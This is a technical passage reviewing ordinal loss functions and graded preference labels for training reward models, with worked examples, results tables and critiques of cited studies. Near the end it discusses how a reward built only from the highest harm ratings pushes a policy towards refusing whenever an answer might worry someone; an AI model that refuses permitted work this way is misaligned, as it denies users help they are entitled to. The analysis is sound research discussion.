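Since $\sigma(\zeta_k-u)$ is the predicted $G_k$, this is the cumulative log loss applied to the predictions of an ordered logit.

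In *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, Rennie and Srebro compared the all-threshold loss with a loss that uses only the two thresholds around the observed rating, and with treating the ratings as unordered classes. On film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the all-threshold loss had the smallest average error, and the difference was statistically very clear. The evidence that it also predicted more ratings exactly was weak ($p<0.14$). Least squares did far worse, with an average error of 1.33 stars. That baseline looks suspiciously poor, though, because always guessing 3 would give an average error of only 1.2 stars if all five ratings were equally common.

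Averaged over a panel, the loss has slope $\sum_k (F_k-G_k)$ with respect to $u$. The mean on a scale from 0 to $K$ is $K-\sum_k F_k$, so the slope is zero when the predicted mean rating equals the panel's mean. If the reward model can give every response its own score, that score depends on the ratings only through their mean. The learned thresholds stretch or compress the scores, but the responses stay in the order that squared error would produce. Weighting the thresholds unequally affects this order in the same way as changing the steps between categories when computing the mean.

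Fitting scores with the ordered logit's own likelihood can rank the responses differently. The table gives the score that maximizes this likelihood for each invented response, with thresholds fixed at -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Response | Mean rating | Score, all-threshold loss | Score, ordered-logit likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.1 | -1.24 | -1.61 |
| D | 1 | -1.39 | -1.00 |

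The all-threshold loss ranks C as slightly more harmful than D, as the mean does, while the likelihood ranks C as clearly less harmful, as the median does. The rankings differ because a single rating can affect the score more under the all-threshold loss. A rating of 4 can add up to 4 to the slope, or 1 for each threshold, compared with at most 1 under the likelihood. Like the median, the likelihood is therefore less sensitive both to misclicks and to ratings from a minority who noticed severe harm.

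### Keeping a network's outputs in order

In *Ordinal Regression with Multiple Output CNN for Age Estimation*, Niu, Zhou and colleagues (2016) trained a network to estimate age from photographs, with a separate output for each age boundary that predicts whether the person is older than that age. The outputs share the earlier layers but have separate final weights, so their predictions can contradict each other. On the harm scale, such a network could predict a 30% chance of a rating above 2 and a 40% chance of one above 3, which implies a probability of -10% for category 3.

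Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, fix this with a design called CORAL. Each output adds its own constant, or bias, to a shared score, so CORAL is a threshold model in which each bias is the negative of a threshold. They prove that the biases are in the right order at the minimum of the loss, even though training doesn't force them to be. Every item above a higher boundary is also above the lower ones, so if two biases were in the wrong order, setting one equal to the other would reduce the loss. In their tests, networks with separate outputs averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 inconsistencies per photograph, depending on the dataset and training run, while CORAL had none.

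*Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) argues that the shared score may limit what the network can express. Its alternative, CORN, predicts the chance that a rating is above $k$ given that it is above $k-1$. Multiplying the conditional probabilities up to a boundary gives the chance of exceeding it. These products can't increase from one boundary to the next, because each factor is at most 1. For response C, the four conditional probabilities are 0.4, 0.75, 0.67 and 1. Their running products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which match C's ratings exactly.

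### One score for two kinds of response

In a threshold model with shared thresholds, raising $u$ lowers every $G_k$, so the predicted cumulative distributions of two responses never cross. The actual distributions cross for A and B and for three other pairs of the invented responses, so the model can't fit both responses in any of these pairs.

Suppose a dataset contained only responses like A and B, in equal numbers. The best ordered logit would give them all the same score and predict the pooled shares for each: 25%, 0%, 50%, 0% and 25%. Its average cross-entropy would be 1.04, compared with 0.35 for a classifier that fits both kinds exactly. The model would overstate disagreement about A, understate it about B, and reward the policy equally for either. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the restriction comes from the form of the model's output.

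One repair is to let the network predict a spread $\tau$ for each response as well as a score:

$$P(S\le k)=\sigma\left(\frac{\zeta_k-u}{\tau}\right).$$

With the evenly spaced thresholds above and a score of 0, a spread close to 0 puts nearly everyone in category 2, as for A. A spread of 5 gives predicted shares of 43%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 43%, which is close to B. But like the mean-and-variance model, this model can't represent a panel in which half choose 1 and half choose 3, unless the thresholds rule out category 2 for every response.

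Letting the spread vary between responses brings back Bond and Lang's objection to ordered probit. If two responses have different spreads, their predicted distributions can cross, so $u$ alone no longer determines which is more harmful, and the developer has to choose a summary of the distributions to compare them. Spreads are also hard to estimate from small panels.

The other repair is to predict the cumulative probabilities without deriving them from a single score. A developer can use CORN, or train an ordinary five-way classifier on the RPS. Both can fit A, B, C and D exactly, but they need four free numbers per response instead of one, learn no spacing between categories, and do not determine which reward to use. CORN also has less data for its later outputs because, as *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) explains, each conditional output trains only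 on examples that passed the previous boundary. If 80% of harm ratings are 2 or lower, the model can learn to distinguish a 3 from a 4 only from the remaining 20%.

Some methods that output a distribution still restrict its shape. *Unimodal-Concentrated Loss* (2022) penalises predictions with more than one peak. That makes sense for a person's age, which has one true value, but it would push a model away from the correct answer for B. Many ordinal methods have only one label per item and must construct a distribution from it. This is known as label enhancement, and *D3O* (2026) describes its own method as an example. A developer with several ratings per response already has evidence of the real distribution and should not replace it with an assumed bell curve.

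### Thresholds for each rater

Rennie and Srebro suggest learning separate thresholds for each user, because people use ratings differently. If $\zeta_{jk}$ is rater $j$'s threshold above category $k$, the model becomes

$$P(S_{ij}\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_{jk}-u_i).$$

A harsh rater has low thresholds on a harm scale. For a response with a score of 1, a rater with thresholds of -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives a 3 or higher 62% of the time. A rater whose thresholds are all lower by 1 does so 82% of the time. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has outer thresholds that are far apart.

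*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the competition's paraphrase ratings, which ran from -5 to 5, one of the four annotators mostly gave unrelated sentences a 0 rather than a negative rating. Two of the others rarely used 0 at all. A model with shared thresholds would treat this difference as random error, whereas a model with separate thresholds for each annotator could give the first annotator a wide middle category.

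Unlike standardising each rater's scores, this method doesn't assume equal steps between ratings. It also estimates the responses' scores at the same time, so it can allow for a rater who received the worst responses. But this works only if raters overlap. If two groups never judge the same or similar responses, the model can't distinguish a harsher group from one that saw more harmful material. Even with overlap, adding the same number to every score and threshold doesn't change the model's predictions. Lakshminarayanan and Teh kept their thresholds fixed partly for this reason, since with separate thresholds the estimated scores might no longer be on the same scale as the ratings.

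A five-level scale needs four thresholds per rater, or 4,000 for a project with 1,000 raters. Many raters may have contributed few ratings, so a sensible compromise is to pull each rater's thresholds towards the shared ones, or to learn only one shift per rater.

Separate thresholds for each rater can't explain the difference between A and B if the same people rated both. Raters who gave A a 2 and B a 0 consider B less harmful than A, while those who gave A a 2 and B a 4 consider it more harmful. Moving a rater's thresholds can change both ratings, but it can't reverse their order. Like standardising, the model can also treat a rater's greater awareness of harm as harshness.

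### Gains over cross-entropy

Most of the experiments supporting these methods used photographs. The table compares order-aware losses with cross-entropy, except for Wen and colleagues, where the baseline is KL divergence. The order-aware method is CORAL for Cao and colleagues and the RPS or its equivalent for the rest.

| Study | Task and measure | Plain loss | Order-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
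| Cao and colleagues | Age, MORPH-2, average error in years | 3.34 | 2.64 |
| Cao and colleagues | Age, AFAD, average error in years | 3.60 | 3.47 |
| Cao and colleagues | Age, CACD, average error in years | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Wen and colleagues | Age, Morph, average error in years | 2.95 | 2.24 |
| Wen and colleagues | Age, ChaLearn16, average error in years | 5.81 | 5.56 |
| Hou and colleagues | Age group, small network trained from scratch, exact matches | 53.0% | 57.0% |
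| Hou and colleagues | Age group, pre-trained VGG network, exact matches | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Hou and colleagues | Image aesthetics, pre-trained VGG network, rank correlation | 0.628 | 0.668 |

The order-aware loss usually reduces error, by amounts ranging from 4% on AFAD to about 24% on Morph, but one pre-trained network did worse with it. The choice of loss within the family matters too. On Morph, Wen and colleagues' model had an average error of 6.41 years when they trained it on the plain earth mover's distance, more than twice the error with KL divergence. *Relaxed Earth Mover's Distances for Chain- and Tree-connected Spaces* (2016) also found the unsquared distance hard to optimise.

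Other design choices can matter as much as the loss. Niu and colleagues reported an error of 3.27 years on MORPH with separate outputs. Cao and colleagues reported 2.83 using the same method with a larger network, and making the outputs consistent reduced the error by only another 0.19. *Ordinal Adaptive Correction* (2025) notes that researchers have questioned many reported gains from specialised losses because of inconsistent data splits and other differences in evaluation.

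Age estimation is also a poor stand-in for ratings that reflect different values, since a person has one true age. Two of Wen and colleagues' other datasets are closer to the ratings a panel would give. In one, 60 people rated each of 5,500 faces for attractiveness from 1 to 5. The other contains photographs that about 210 people rated from 1 to 10. The table gives the KL divergence between the predicted and actual rating distributions, where lower is better.

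| Training loss | Faces | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores order | 0.139 | 0.120 |
| Squared quadratic form distance (equivalent to the RPS) | 0.112 | 0.121 |
| Cumulative Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.128 | 0.112 |

Both cumulative losses did better on the faces, but only one did better on the photographs. This is encouraging evidence that using the order of the rating scale helps a model predict how opinions vary, although few reward-modelling projects could collect 60 ratings per item.

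None of these experiments involved training a reward model. Ignatev and colleagues came closer by using two of Wen and colleagues' losses to fine-tune a language model on ratings of sarcasm and paraphrases. Their fine-tuned models ranked below a method that prompted larger models with each annotator's past ratings. That result is weak evidence about the losses, because the models differed in size and the team used fine-tuning for only some of the competition's tasks.

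## Graded comparisons between two responses

Thresholds can also divide the difference between two rewards into grades, which is useful when annotators say how much better one response is than another. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. HelpSteer2-Preference has three grades in each direction: slightly better (1), better (2), and much better (3).

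The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines define the grades by the gap in quality. Annotators should choose "much better" if one response is correct and the other isn't, and "better" if one is clearly better but the other is still appropriate. "Slightly better" is for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference, so it covers both small improvements that everyone would notice and differences in style that people disagree about.

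### Four ways to use the grade

Let $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and let $m$ be the numerical grade.

**Dropping the grade** leaves the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, in which every comparison counts equally. Most developers still do this, and no way of using the grade has become standard, according to Lambert. The model can still learn larger gaps for clearer differences because annotators agree on those more often, but this works only if agreement is a good enough guide to the strength of a preference. It fails when annotators all agree on a slight preference, because the model can't distinguish a response that always wins by a little from one that always wins by a lot.

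**A margin** goes inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

Setting a margin $m$ for each grade assumes that the developer knows how far apart the rewards should be. In a threshold model, $\sigma(\Delta-m)$ is the probability that an annotator perceives a difference greater than $m$. The loss sets no upper limit on the reward gap $\Delta$, so it pushes the gap for a "slightly better" pair towards 1 and beyond, and does not penalise even a gap of 10 for being too large.

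**Scaling** multiplies the loss by the grade:

$$-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

Giving a "much better" comparison three times the weight of a "slightly better" one has the same effect as including it three times in the dataset. This assumes that one strong preference should count as much as three slight ones. Suppose one annotator finds X much better than Y and two find Y slightly better. If the developer trains on all three answers, X has a weight of 3 and Y has a weight of 2, so the model learns a 60% chance that X wins, even though two of the three annotators preferred Y.

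**A soft preference label** turns the grade into a target probability $p$:

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Afsharrad and colleagues trace this treatment to a 2024 paper on Apple's language models, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of $p$ for four grades. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so the gap $\Delta$ is 2.94 for $p=0.95$ and 1.10 for $p=0.75$. This treatment assumes that strength of preference can stand in for the probability of being preferred.

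The table compares the losses for several reward gaps, using soft labels of 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better". A negative gap means the model gives a higher score to the response that annotators judged worse.

| Grade and reward gap | Grade dropped | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, gap 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Slightly better, gap 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
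| Slightly better, gap -3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 2.30 |
| Much better, gap 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Much better, gap 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Much better, gap -3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 2.90 |

Only the soft-label loss penalises a gap for being too large. A larger gap in the right direction always lowers the other three losses.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference, object that the margin loss is high, at 2.13, on a "much better" pair that the model already ranks correctly. They suggest this could push the model away from correct predictions. The loss still pushes the gap for that pair in the right direction, so any damage would have to come through its effect on other pairs. Wang and colleagues also argue that scaling makes training more robust, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences and the scaled loss gives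 those less weight.

### Small gains from a margin in Llama 2

Meta's researchers tested two sets of margins on their helpfulness reward model. The small margins ran from 0 for the weakest grade to 1 for the strongest, and the large ones from 0 to 3. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that the model ranked correctly.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
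|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Even without a margin, accuracy was nearly 25 points higher for the strongest grade than for the weakest. The grades therefore carry information, but much of it already shows in how predictable the winner is. Adding a margin raised average accuracy by at most 0.5 points. It also split the model's scores into two clusters, especially with the large margins. The researchers noted that this could affect later reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

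Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta still used the grades to filter out pairs of similar responses. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta kept only pairs with the two strongest grades and treated those grades as the same.

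*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports more success with a margin based on a calculated preference strength. Adding the margin to all the data improved the reward model. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only a little because the responses already differed so much. Combining it with soft labels was particularly effective on these pairs.

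### The 2024 comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues compared three of the treatments on the same data, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. They trained each version twice, once starting from the base model and once from a model already trained with squared error to predict helpfulness. That helpfulness model scored 93.0 on RewardBench by itself. The table gives the RewardBench scores for each version.

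| Bradley-Terry loss | Starting from the base model | Starting from the squared-error model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade dropped | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaling did best from both starting points, and the margin did not help when training started from the base model. The combination that scored 93.7 also depended on the new comparisons. When the researchers instead derived comparisons from the old helpfulness ratings, the same procedure scored only 92.9, no better than the squared-error model it started from.

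The differences are small given how the researchers measured them. They tested four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each training run on RewardBench and reported the best score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to evaluate them. Compared with dropping the grade, scaling scored 3.2 points higher on difficult chat prompts and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning.

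In the 2025 HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that RewardBench was becoming saturated, with the best models scoring above 95%. They also noted that the benchmark formats correct and incorrect answers to its maths problems differently, so a model could pick the winner from the format. They moved to newer benchmarks but kept the scaled loss, citing the 2024 result. In their new data, one company's annotators gave stronger judgements than another's, so scaling gives their comparisons more weight in training, even if the two groups differ only in how they use the scale.

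### Grades as shares of the population

Liu and colleagues provide a theory for soft labels. They start from the share of the whole population that would prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$. An annotator's answer becomes a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". Their one assumption is that these numbers are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

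Averaging many people's judgments can give an accurate estimate, an effect called the wisdom of the crowd. In a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its average depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, every scale that satisfies the assumption would therefore lead to the same reward model. With limited data, a finer scale can help because its labels can be less noisy. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, a yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.8 and has a variance of 0.16. A three-level label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 has the same average but a variance of 0.06. Replacing each 0.5 with a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 would turn it back into the yes-or-no label.

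Liu and colleagues' main theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model with a low training loss will also do well on new data. They prove that the complexity with graded labels is never higher than with binary labels, and never lower than with the exact population shares. The theorem doesn't quantify the reduction, and it holds only if the labels are unbiased. Labels can't be unbiased if the population share is outside their range. For example, labels between 0.05 and 0.95 can't average to a share of 0.99.

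To test the theory, the researchers needed labels at several levels of detail for the same pairs. They used a large reward model in place of the population and converted its reward differences into probabilities. They then drew random labels with two levels (0 and 1), three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) or five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), and trained two small models on each type of label. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench over five runs.

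| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were at most about half a point, similar to the variation between runs.

A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 pairs. Models trained entirely on ties failed, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly. Smaller shares of ties did little harm. With 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy was 77.5 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma, compared with 76.6 and 83.2 with no ties. This is a reason to doubt the HelpSteer practice of leaving ties out of reward model training, at least when the loss can learn from ties.

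In the first experiment, the researchers used a reward model's probabilities to generate labels that were unbiased by construction. The experiment supports the theory's prediction about noise, but it can't show whether people's grades are unbiased.

### One label for two situations

Annotators' grades are unlikely to satisfy the assumption unless someone tells them what the grades mean. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a guideline that "slightly better" should mean 75% of the population thinks the response is better, and "slightly worse" should mean 25% does. Without this guideline, a developer who converts "slightly better" to 0.75 treats the strength of a preference as the share of people who hold it.

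The table shows the average label in three situations if "much better" counts as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75 and "much worse" as 0. In the last column, annotators follow the guideline and estimate the share correctly.

| Situation | Annotators grade their own preference | Annotators follow the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute: 75% much prefer X, 25% much prefer Y | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Small improvement: everyone slightly prefers X | 0.75 | 1 |
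| Large improvement: everyone much prefers X | 1 | 1 |

When annotators grade their own preferences, the dispute and the small improvement get the same label, so training aims for a reward gap of 1.10 in both. But a quarter of people strongly object to X in the dispute, while nobody does in the small improvement. The small improvement also violates the unbiasedness assumption, because everyone prefers X but the average label is only 0.75.

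The guideline fixes the bias, but the label no longer records how strong a preference is, so a small improvement gets the same label as a large one. A single number per pair cannot represent both the strength of a preference and the share of annotators who hold it.

Annotators who follow the guideline also have to predict other people's opinions rather than give their own. In Rastogi and colleagues' image study, the gaps between demographic groups shrank when raters predicted how harmful others would find an image. Under this guideline, an annotator who notices a problem that most people would miss should report the majority's view.

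### Learned thresholds on the reward difference

Afsharrad and colleagues criticise margins, scaling and soft labels for relying on numbers that the developer picks by hand. They apply the ordered logit to the difference between two rewards. For grades from -3 to 3, where positive grades favour the first response, six thresholds divide the range of differences into seven intervals, one for each grade. They learn the thresholds together with the reward model during training.

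Suppose the thresholds are -3, -1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts a 20% chance of a tie, and chances of 24%, 26% and 12% that the annotator rates the first response slightly better, better or much better. The remaining 18% is the chance that the annotator prefers the second response. The loss for a "slightly better" label is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises again for larger gaps, whereas a margin sets only a lower limit on the gap.

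The next table gives the reward gap that minimizes the loss in two of the situations above when the developer trains on every annotator's answer. "Unlimited" means that a larger gap always lowers the loss.

| Treatment | Everyone slightly prefers X | 75% much prefer X, 25% much prefer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Grade dropped | unlimited | 1.1 |
| Margin | unlimited | 3.7 |
| Scaled | unlimited | 1.1 |
| Soft label (0.75 and 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
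| Thresholds as above | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The threshold model separates the two situations, but it gives the disputed pair a reward gap nearly four times that of the small improvement, which nobody opposes. Some preference for X in the disputed pair is defensible if strong opinions deserve more weight, since the average grade is 1.5 there and 1 for the small improvement. But the gap of 3.7 is much larger than these averages justify, because the model has only one reward difference per pair and assumes the same spread of opinion around every difference.

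Afsharrad and colleagues did not train on individual answers, so their experiments don't test this. They used the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 preference labels, which NVIDIA had already filtered, averaged and rounded. A dispute like the one above either disappears from such data or becomes a clean 3 or -3. The middle category is also an artefact of averaging, because annotators could not choose 0. The learned thresholds therefore describe NVIDIA's processed labels and are weak evidence of how annotators distinguish adjacent grades.

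### Keeping the thresholds from growing

To stop the rewards and thresholds from growing without limit, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of $\lambda\sum_k \zeta_k^2$ to the loss, where the $\zeta_k$ are the thresholds. Because the rewards must fit between the thresholds, the penalty also limits the rewards.

The researchers found that with $\lambda=0$, the outer thresholds kept growing throughout training. With $\lambda=1$, they all settled early. With $\lambda=0.1$, they moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, and the reward model became less reliable during the jumps. The researchers excluded checkpoints from those jumps, so the method needs closer monitoring than a plain Bradley-Terry loss.

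They tested three versions. Two maximise the likelihood of the ordered logit, one with symmetric thresholds ($\zeta_{-k}=-\zeta_k$) and the other with each threshold free. The third uses the all-threshold loss. The printed formula for this loss treats a tie and a slight preference for the first response identically. This may only be an error in the notation, but if the code does the same, the third version would be at a disadvantage.

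### Results in twelve configurations

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of the two datasets. They tested the trained models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark in which the wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word. The table summarises the scores across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

| Method | Average score over the 12 | Times best |
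|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, symmetric likelihood | 71.1 | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4 | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1 | 1 |
| Thresholds, all-threshold loss | 68.0 | 1 |
| Thresholds, free likelihood | 67.6 | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8 | 1 |

The symmetric version is the best single choice here, but it ranged from 4.1 points better to 3.9 points worse than the best hand-tuned method in each configuration. The other two threshold versions scored lower on average than both scaling and margins, so learning the thresholds from data does not by itself explain the improvement. The two benchmark comparisons also leave out plain Bradley-Terry, so we can't tell from them how much any of the methods gained from the grades.

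All the experiments used one random seed, and a test with noisy labels suggests that chance could account for differences of this size. The researchers moved varying proportions of the training labels up or down one level at random. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3 with the original labels, 80.8 with three quarters of the labels moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. More noise should not improve a model, so a difference of nearly four points between two runs is probably mostly chance.

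Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned thresholds for this robustness. A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. If a model does as well after every grade has changed, its benchmark accuracy must depend mostly on the direction of the preference. When the researchers replaced labels with random ones, which reverses some preferences, accuracy fell to 75.7 with half of the labels replaced and 53.2 with all of them replaced.

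### Predicting the grade

A threshold model can also predict how strong a preference is. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric version predicted about 55% of the grades exactly and 85% to within one level. On a held-out test set of 448 HelpSteer2 pairs, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. The datasets differ, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting alone, but the same HelpSteer2 model reached 60.2% and 95.7% on its training data. The test figures are the better guide to performance on new comparisons.

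Even 72.5% is less impressive when compared with a model that always predicts a tie. Such a model would be within one level about 55% of the time, because about 22% of the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole are 0 and another 33% are 1 or -1.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their model with reward models trained on the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, to which they fitted thresholds afterwards. These models' predictions were within one level of the label on only 37% to 49% of the test pairs, which is worse than always predicting a tie. The researchers conclude that the thresholds and rewards need to be trained together, but models that do worse than a constant guess are a poor baseline. The fitted thresholds may have been too wide or too narrow for new data, since the researchers chose them using reward differences on pairs the models had trained on.

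### Are the errors really 87% smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how much higher a reward model scores the worse of two RewardBench responses when it ranks them in the wrong order. The average gap over all the errors was 3.827 for plain Bradley-Terry and 0.501 for the symmetric threshold model, a reduction of 87%. They conclude that the threshold model makes its mistakes with low confidence, which would make it safer for reinforcement learning.

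The comparison uses raw reward units, and the paper describes no adjustment for the two models' different scales. The threshold penalty keeps one model's rewards small, but the plain model has no similar limit. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 10 would reduce its average error by 90% without changing any rankings. A fairer test would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

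The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the scale, fell 35%, from 433 to 282. This is better evidence that the threshold model improved on plain Bradley-Terry, although it comes from one pair of models.

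## How the label choice reaches the trained policy

Reinforcement learning usually needs one reward per response, so a developer whose reward model predicts a distribution of ratings must still reduce that distribution to a single number. Some ways of doing this undo the benefit of predicting a distribution.

### Reading one reward off a distribution

The usual choice is the expected score. If a reward model predicts the panel's shares perfectly, so that $q_k = p_k$ for every category, its expected score is

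$$\sum_k k\,q_k = \sum_k k\,p_k = \bar{s}.$$

The expected score is the mean rating, which is also what a perfectly trained squared-error model outputs. For response C, both are 1.1. In practice, the models make different errors, so their rewards may differ, but the target is the same. Training a policy on the expected score doesn't discourage the polarised response B any more than it discourages A.

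The developer has to use the spread as well to change the target. Dorka does this with the utility $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\lambda r}]$, where $r$ is a reward drawn from the predicted distribution and a larger $\lambda$ makes low rewards count for more. Suppose the reward is minus the harm rating and $\lambda$ is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The five harm categories then have utilities of -1, -2, -4, -8 and -16. Reversing the signs and subtracting 1 gives the numbering 0, 1, 3, 7, 15. A squared-error model trained on ratings renumbered this way could therefore learn the same reward without predicting a distribution, but predicting the distribution lets the developer choose $\lambda$ after training.

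A variance penalty can rank responses in ways that no renumbering of the scale can. If the harm score is the mean plus half the variance, A scores 2, B scores 4, C scores 2.3 and D scores 1. But a response that all ten raters called severe would also score 4, and any heavier penalty would rank B as worse than that response, even though half the panel saw no harm in B. The penalty counts unusually favourable ratings against a response as well as unfavourable ones. An upper quantile of harm avoids this problem because it never falls when a rating rises.

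The predicted distribution can also act as a filter that rejects responses whose share of "severe" ratings exceeds a limit, with the rest ranked by their mean rating. Or the reward could depend on the user, so that responses to someone who asks for short answers get the rewards typical of raters who like brevity. This requires information about the raters, because the share of each rating doesn't show who gave it.

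### The safest of four responses

Suppose the four invented responses are the candidates in best-of-four sampling. The table ranks them from least to most harmful.

| Rule | Ranking, with harm scores | Response selected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal steps | D (1), C (1.1), A and B (2) | D |
| Median | C (0), D (1), A and B (2) | C |
| 90th percentile | D (1), A (2), B and C (4) | D |

B's median here is halfway between its two middle ratings. If the developer used the more favourable of those ratings instead, B would tie with C for first place. D ranks first by both the mean and the 90th percentile. Its mean is only 0.1 better than C's, so a small prediction error could reverse the choice when using the mean. At the 90th percentile, C is three categories worse than D.

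In reinforcement learning, these margins matter as well as the order. Under the policy that maximises the objective $J$, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting policy writes A, B, C and D equally often, and the reward is minus the harm score. The next table gives the share of the panel's ratings that would be "severe" for the maximising policy's responses.

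| Rule | Before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.4% |
| Median | 17.5% | 16.3% | 19.6% |
| 90th percentile | 17.5% | 2.4% | under 0.1% |

After training with the median as the reward and a $\beta$ of 0.25, the policy writes C 98% of the time and receives more severe ratings than before.

Selection can make responses like C common even if they are rare at the start. If only 5% of a policy's responses resemble C and the rest resemble D, best-of-N sampling on the median picks a response like C whenever one is available. That happens 5% of the time with one candidate, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the one in this example already predicts every median correctly and the minority's ratings have no effect on the label.

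### When disagreement is only a matter of taste

Penalising disagreement can favour a conventional answer over one that most raters prefer. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, one user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of *Jabberwocky*, and annotators disagreed about which poem was better. Suppose seven of ten raters give an adventurous poem a 4 for helpfulness and three give it a 1, while all ten give a conventional poem a 3. The adventurous poem has the higher mean, 3.1, but its 10th percentile is at or near 1, so a cautious rule would choose the conventional one. Over many prompts, this could train a policy to write answers that everyone finds acceptable but few people love.

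Outputs may become bland even without a penalty. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that training against a single reward model tends to make outputs more uniform.

Refusals are a more serious case because nearly everyone would rate them harmless, so a reward based only on the highest harm ratings favours refusing whenever a real answer might worry someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgements of harmlessness, and it scored the more helpful of two responses higher 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. One compromise is to use an upper quantile for harm and the mean for helpfulness. Disagreements about style then lower the reward less, but the developer still has to decide how much helpfulness justifies a given risk.

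### Two AI judges in the training loop

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested several of these ideas on a trained policy in *Judging the Judges*. They started from Rubrics as Rewards, a method in which an AI judge reads a response alongside a list of criteria for that prompt and gives an overall rating. The rating is the reward, with no separate reward model.

Their version uses two judges and keeps more of each one's judgement. When judge $j$ rates a response from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability $p_j(k)$ to each digit. The researchers calculate the expected rating, the variance and a confidence weight:

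$$E_j = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_j(k), \qquad V_j = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (k-E_j)^2\,p_j(k), \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}.$$

The reward is the average of the judges' expected ratings, weighted by $c_j$, then divided by 5. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and another gives equal probability to 1 and 5. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and their weights are 1 and 0.2. The weighted average is 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

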